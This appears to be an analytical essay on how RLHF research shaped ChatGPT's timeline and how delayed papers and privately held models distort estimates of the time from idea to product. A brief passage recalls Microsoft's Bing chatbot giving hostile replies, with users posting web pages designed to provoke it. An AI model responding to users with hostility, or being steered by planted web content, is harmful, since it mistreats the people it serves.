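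Christiano also thought the method would probably have been developed without his team. Schulman already worked on reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano thought he would probably have built this or "something else equally good". Christiano did not calculate how much sooner ChatGPT appeared because of RLHF research. In a footnote, he said that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week would do no major harm, and he called his estimates of his own influence wild guesses.

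ChatGPT had a newer base model than GPT-3 as well as RLHF, and OpenAI had been offering instruction-following models trained without reinforcement learning since January 2021. The main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was therefore wrong to say that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

The critic's other arguments are better. One is that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF training, except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The critic thought a year and a half had passed since GPT-3's release, but it was two and a half years. That strengthens the argument, because rivals had even more time to adopt a supposedly obvious method. But LaMDA shows that a rival's failure to release a chatbot is poor evidence that it couldn't build one.

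The critic also argued that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over the offensive or controversial output that had ruined earlier chatbots. Another participant suggested that supervised fine-tuning might be almost as good as RLHF at producing good answers but worse at preventing bad ones. If so, RLHF could have affected the launch date without making ChatGPT much more capable, because managers are reluctant to release a chatbot that may embarrass them.

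The critic cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and that the result was close to unsellable. But the writer Gwern Branwen had only guessed that Bing was trained this way, and another commenter thought the problem was badly done supervised training. Bing also searched the web, so users could post pages designed to provoke it. A supporter of the opposite view could cite Character.AI, a popular chatbot service that seemed to rely on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, though nobody in the discussion knew whether it also used RLHF.

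Schulman's opinion carries more weight, since he led the creation of ChatGPT. When Patel asked whether an outsider could have made it by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, he said that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. Even excellent human answers are hard for a model to imitate perfectly, because they may be unlike anything it would produce. He thought that several rounds, with people editing the model's own outputs each time, could have come "pretty close" with real effort.

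That supports Christiano on reinforcement learning but gives less support to the idea that good dialogues alone would have been enough, because Schulman's alternative still depends on people repeatedly correcting the model. Some participants in the online discussion used "RLHF" broadly, to include supervised training on highly rated outputs, as in FeedME. By that definition, much of Schulman's substitute for RLHF would count as RLHF.

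The chronology shows that an instruction-following product did not need PPO, since customers had been using such products for 22 months before text-davinci-003. It also shows that RLHF was ready before other things ChatGPT depended on. OpenAI had published the full method for general requests by January 2022, before it had a GPT-3.5 chat assistant, a large set of dialogues or a decision to launch. If the method had been ready a month or two later, OpenAI could probably still have launched in November, unless the delay had also held up collecting the data that ChatGPT reused.

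If RLHF had been delayed by a year, OpenAI would have had to choose between waiting for it and launching a chatbot trained only with supervised fine-tuning. We can't tell from the dates whether that chatbot would have been safe enough to release or good enough to attract a million users in five days, because the version OpenAI launched had been trained with PPO.

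## How publication delay changes estimates of idea-to-product time

Estimates of how quickly a research result becomes a product usually count from the paper's publication to the product's launch. The launch date is public and easy to find, but a paper can come out more than a year after the work it describes, which makes development look shorter by the length of that delay.

Idea-to-product time is the time between the first statement or demonstration of a method and its use in a product available to outsiders. The measured figure depends on how late the records are at each end:

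$$\text{measured interval} = \text{true interval} - \text{delay in recording the start} + \text{delay in recording the end}$$

Suppose a team has a method working on January 1, posts a paper about it on October 1 and launches a product on December 31. The true interval is 364 days, but counting from the paper gives only 91, because the paper came out 273 days after the method worked. If the only record of the launch were a news story published 30 days later, the measured interval would be 121 days.

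When both ends of an interval are dated from late records, the delays can largely cancel out. The GPT-3 and InstructGPT papers reached arXiv 645 days apart. The interval from GPT-3's presentation at NeurIPS 2020 to the opening of NeurIPS 2022 is 721 days, only 12% longer, even though both conference dates are more than six months later than the arXiv dates. The error is largest when one date comes from a record with a long delay and the other from a record with a short delay, as with a paper and a launch.

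### Four start dates for ChatGPT

Four dates in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT could reasonably mark the start of ChatGPT's development. ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 was recorded without delay, so estimates of idea-to-product time differ only by which start date is used.

| Start date | Days to ChatGPT | Delay in recording the start | Share of the longest interval hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
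| Beta, January 2021 | 668 to 698 | None | None |
| Announcement, January 27, 2022 | 307 | 361 to 391 days | 54% to 56% |
| arXiv version, March 4, 2022 | 271 | 397 to 427 days | 59% to 61% |
| NeurIPS opening, November 28, 2022 | 2 | 666 to 696 days | More than 99% |

Measuring from the arXiv date leaves out about 60% of the interval that began with the beta. This suggests that OpenAI took nine months to go from an instruction-following model to ChatGPT, when it actually took 22 or 23. The conference date gives an absurd answer, but a program that collects publication dates from proceedings would produce it without warning.

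The 60% figure applies to instruction tuning in general, but the paper's main subject is RLHF, which the beta model did not use. OpenAI trained the paper's RLHF models sometime between the beta and the announcement, so measuring from the arXiv date omits at least 12% of their idea-to-product time (36 of 307 days) and at most about 60%.

By Ouyang's account, the project began before the beta, when someone proposed it shortly before the API launch on June 11, 2020. ChatGPT was released 902 days after that launch, and counting from the arXiv date leaves out 70% of that time.

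### When the product comes before the paper

If the January 2021 beta counts as the product, OpenAI had a product 13 to 14 months before it posted the paper on arXiv, so the measured idea-to-product time is between −427 and −397 days. Someone compiling a table of such intervals might well delete a negative number as a mistake and lose one of the most informative cases.

The result is negative because the beta came before the arXiv version. The beta came 204 to 234 days after the API launched on June 11, 2020, and the arXiv version came 631 days after the launch. Subtracting 631 from 204 to 234 gives −427 to −397 days. The project probably took seven or eight months to reach its first customers, perhaps a little longer if the proposal came well before the API launch.

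It is debatable whether the beta counts as a product. VentureBeat described it as a pilot with "select customers", but some of those customers had built the models into their own products. Under a stricter definition, the models became a product when they became the default on the API, which happened on the day OpenAI announced the paper, 36 days before the arXiv version. If the definition requires PPO, the end date moves to the release of text-davinci-003, 269 days after the arXiv version. The interval measured for the same paper therefore depends on the definition of a product.

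The end date can also depend on the customer's location. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies sometimes released a model later in the EU and UK, or never released it there, so the idea-to-product time for the same model can differ between Europe and the US.

Unlike OpenAI, Google published its research before releasing a product. It published FLAN on September 3, 2021 and opened its chat assistant, Bard, to the public 564 days later, on March 21, 2023. OpenAI took 271 days from arXiv paper to public chatbot, which makes it look more than twice as fast as Google. But counting from its beta, OpenAI took 668 to 698 days, longer than Google.

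This reversal is uncertain because FLAN also existed before its preprint. If Google had a working model by late April 2021, its interval would be at least as long as OpenAI's. FLAN is also less closely connected to Bard than InstructGPT is to ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly on the same data. Still, the comparison shows that publication habits alone can determine which company appears faster.

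### How long papers normally wait

OpenAI was slow to describe a model its customers already had. Studies of research publishing help show whether the next stage, from preprint to conference, was also unusual.

*TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured this stage for computer security. It searched for 2,537 papers from the field's four top-ranked conferences in 2024 and 2025 among 27,749 preprints from arXiv's security category. A paper and a preprint matched if they shared at least one author and at least 55% of the distinct words in their two titles combined. The search found preprints for 742 papers, or 29.2%. The median preprint came out 154 days before the conference. A quarter came out 47 days or less before it, and a tenth came out more than 442 days before.

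Barbieri and colleagues counted to the first day of the month of each conference, so the true delays are typically a little longer. The matching rule misses papers whose titles changed substantially, but false matches are probably rare, since 93.7% of the matched pairs had the same title. Security researchers may also have different habits from people who work on language models.

*Is preprint the future of science?* (Xie, Shen and Wang, 2021) found a much longer delay in a much larger sample of 2.8 million preprints from all fields, posted between 1991 and 2020. ArXiv preprints that were later published in a journal or at a conference took about 400 days on average to appear there. The average was about seven months in biology and 822 days in economics. Much of the difference from the security study is probably due to the inclusion of journals, which tend to be slower than conferences. A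 few very slow papers also raise an average more than a median.

| Paper | Preprint to conference |
|---|---|
| T0 | 192 days |
| GPT-3 | 193 days |
| FLAN | 234 days |
| InstructGPT | 269 days |
| Median in computer security | 154 days |

All four papers took longer than the security median, but none of the delays was extreme. Posting a paper before the review decision was also normal. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang et al., 2021) found arXiv versions of 1,158 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, of which 948 had been posted before the conference announced its decisions. In 2020 the share was 91%.

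Rejection can delay publication by a year or more, because authors often resubmit elsewhere. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that a search for the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 found 680, of which 427 had been published in other venues or at a later NeurIPS. The others it found were only on arXiv or elsewhere online. A paper's date in conference proceedings may therefore come from a second or third submission, and the proceedings would not show this.

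These studies all start counting from a preprint or a submission, so they cannot measure the 13 to 14 months between OpenAI's beta and its paper. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) comes closer by measuring how old language models were when researchers published tests of them. For each of 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, Gabashvili counted the days between the release of the newest identifiable model tested and the publication date. The median was 474 days overall, 509 for conference papers and 218 for preprints.

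Most of this delay came before journals received the manuscripts, so faster peer review would not remove it. For 545 journal articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of 137 more days. The earlier period includes choosing a model, running the tests, writing the paper and sometimes being rejected by another journal, and Gabashvili could not separate these.

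Gabashvili's figures mostly cover outsiders testing a finished product, whereas OpenAI was describing its own model. The figures still suggest that papers about a model often appear more than a year after its release, and that using preprint dates solves only part of the problem. Because they count from public release, they also leave out any time the company spent using the model privately.

### Models held back and methods published late

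Holding a model back lengthens its true idea-to-product time. If the company also keeps the model secret, outsiders record the start later by the same number of days, so the interval they measure doesn't change. An outsider who first hears of a model on launch day could measure an interval of zero whether the company had held it for a week or a year.

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's post *How useful is the information you get*. OpenAI also kept o1, a later model, secret for ten months. But Redwood Research thinks companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, largely because of competition.

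Later evidence shows that private use before release is still routine. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) states that leading companies first use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have gone through such a period. (The paper first appeared in December 2025, but its current version dates from May 2026 or later.)

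In November 2026, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimated how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one. The estimate used a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The chart dated each internal model from when most employees could use it. Between late February and late September 2026, the best internal model was ahead by about five points on average on a capability index. Converting that lead into time requires knowing how fast the index was rising. Five points would equal five months at one point a month, or two months at two and a half points a month.

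Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report on employees' fears about models their companies had not released. A model that is never released has no end date, so it can't be included in a list of idea-to-product times.

Companies also hold back papers. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report, including a researcher's remark that "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers published the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, in 2017. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind's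 managers blocked some papers altogether. Both pages depend on the Financial Times report, which is based on accounts from current and former employees, so they count as one piece of evidence.

An embargo makes a method seem to start up to six months later than it did. If Google put the method into a product during those months, an outsider counting from the paper's publication would get a negative interval, as with OpenAI's beta.

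### Whether the bias has grown

The delays on record do not show a steady increase.

| Case | Delay | What the delay separates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first instruction-following model, 2021 | 13 to 14 months | Outside use and the arXiv paper |
| FeedME, 2022 | About 10 months | Default use on the API and a public description |
| GPT-4 | About 7 months | End of main training and release |
| o1 | 10 months | Secret development and release |
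| DeepMind's "strategic" papers, 2025 | Up to 6 months | A paper and its permitted publication |
| Leading models, 2026 | Weeks or months | First internal use and release |

The oldest delay in the table is also the longest, but the rows measure different things, so we can't use them to tell whether delays have grown or shrunk. Late disclosure happened before 2025, as with FeedME, the method behind OpenAI's default models of January 2022.

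Publishing habits have probably changed more than the time from training to release. In 2021 OpenAI was slow to write up its work, perhaps because the work was unfinished. By 2025 DeepMind reportedly had a policy of delaying papers, and some methods had no publication date. Publication delay therefore probably biases estimates for DeepMind's methods more than it used to. For models, the evidence on the time from training to release conflicts. Redwood Research points to competition as a reason for faster releases, while Brinton's calculation and Mills's report indicate that a substantial gap remained in 2026.

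Gabashvili's yearly figures seem to show growth more clearly, with the median age of a tested model rising from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then falling to 531 in 2026. But part of the rise was unavoidable, because most of the models that researchers wanted to test in 2023 had come out within the previous year or so. Gabashvili also restricted the sample to models released in 2023 or later, but this doesn't remove the problem, because none of those models could be more than a year old by the end of 2023.

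If AI development has sped up, a publication delay of the same length now distorts estimates of idea-to-product time more. In 2023, 68.9% of the publications came out after the developer had released a successor to the tested model, compared with 97% in 2026. A six-month recording delay would hide about a quarter of an idea-to-product interval as long as the one from the beta to ChatGPT, but nearly three-quarters of a 250-day interval.

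### The cases that never enter the count

People study the path from GPT-3 to ChatGPT because it led to a famous product. They rarely write chronologies of methods that failed or that companies never used. An average idea-to-product time based only on successes is therefore likely to be too short.

Suppose researchers publish ten methods on the same day. Three reach a product after one year, three after four years and four never do. Someone who collects cases two years after publication finds only the three products that took one year. The median for all ten methods is four years. This error comes from the missing cases, so exact dates would not fix it.

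Xie and colleagues had the same problem in their data. Papers on medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, seemed to take only 103 days to reach a journal. The server had opened only in June 2019, so the slower papers were probably still under review when the researchers collected their data in October 2020.

Estimates of the share of preprints that are eventually published differ. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that 77% were eventually published in a journal, at a conference or in a similar venue. Xie and colleagues put the share at 41% across all fields. Lin and colleagues allowed at least a year and a half for every preprint to be published, and they used a language model to find preprints published under a different title, which accounted for 11 of the 77 percentage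 points. That part of the estimate is rough, because the model was right in only 78% of test cases.

A median delay describes only the papers that have both a start and an end date. The security study found preprints for fewer than a third of the conference papers, so its 154-day median describes only those. The missing share may be larger for products, and nobody has a list of all the methods that companies tried. The chat assistants that Google and Anthropic kept private in 2021 and 2022 are known only because the companies chose to mention them.

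### What a forecaster can do with these intervals

Whether the bias matters depends on where the forecast starts. Past intervals from paper to product are a sensible guide to when a product will follow a new paper, because the new paper was probably delayed too. This works only if companies keep publishing at the same point in their work, and DeepMind's embargo is a reason to doubt that they will.

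The same interval misleads someone who starts from a method's first success inside a company. Suppose an employee reveals that a new method began working on January 1, 2027. Adding the 271 days from InstructGPT's arXiv paper to ChatGPT gives a mass-market product in late September 2027. Adding the 668 to 698 days from the beta to ChatGPT gives a date between October 30 and November 29, 2028. One past case is a poor basis for either prediction, but the choice of start date moves the forecast by more than a year.

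Publication delay also affects estimates of what companies can do now. If a company keeps its best model private for five months, a graph of public releases shows what the company could do five months ago. A constant delay shifts the whole line without changing its slope, but progress looks slower if the delay grows and faster if it shrinks.

Epoch AI allows for this delay when comparing companies' computing costs with the models they produced. It matches spending in one period with models released a quarter later, because a company pays for computing several months before the public sees the result. For MiniMax, a Chinese developer, it compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. A fixed three-month shift is crude but better than assuming no delay.

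AI researchers expect the gap to matter more if models become able to do AI research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly answered a question about what companies would do with such models. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. One participant thought a company would keep its largest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The launch date would then be that of a cheaper model, not the largest one.

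Two proposals from late 2026 would delay companies' use of new models to help develop more capable ones. Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a company to have the model in public use for at least 90 days first. Patel's main concern is safety, but forecasters could also learn more from release dates under such a rule, because a company could no longer build several generations of models in private, each with the help of the last.

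### Slow or fast deployment

ChatGPT's history offers some support for the view that AI will spread quickly. OpenAI probably took seven or eight months to turn a proposal into a model that customers could use. Once its managers decided to launch a chatbot, the staff needed only two weeks to release it. No regulator had to approve it, and the public could use it through a web page.

The same history also supports the view that deployment will be slow. Customers had an instruction-following model for almost two years before OpenAI offered the public a chatbot, and Google waited a year and a half after FLAN to do the same. Correcting for publication delay strengthens this view, because it lengthens the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT from an apparent nine months to 22 or 23. However, OpenAI spent some of that time on a better base model and new training data, so hesitation explains only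 part of the gap.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If finding a drug took three years and testing it took seven, an instant discovery would still leave a wait of seven years. They don't regard existing institutions as fixed, so they treat this delay as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the underlying view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

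They contrast their position with the belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles. On that view, past delays are a poor basis for predicting future ones, because the people and organizations that caused them would no longer set the pace. ChatGPT's history can't be used to test this claim, because humans built and launched it.

Google's dates fit the institutional argument fairly well. The company offered the public no chatbot in the 453 days between the FLAN preprint and ChatGPT's launch, then opened Bard 111 days after that launch. Google's technology presumably improved in the meantime, but a rival's success seems a more likely reason for the timing than a technical breakthrough. Bard's release also shows how quickly an organization can change course, which supports the opposing argument.

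Neither company's history provides much evidence about hospitals, courts or factories, where Kapoor and colleagues expect the longest delays. Idea-to-product time ends when outsiders can use a product, and most of the changes Kapoor and colleagues describe come after that. A chatbot is also unusually easy to adopt, because one person can try it without asking an employer or buying equipment.

OpenAI's beta shows that products don't always follow papers, and ChatGPT shows that a language model can reach a mass audience within about two years of its first commercial predecessor, but these cases don't show how often either happens. To find out, someone would have to pick a set of methods before knowing which would succeed, such as every method for training language models posted on arXiv in 2021, and record how many had reached a product after one, two and five years. That set would still leave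 out methods that companies never published.
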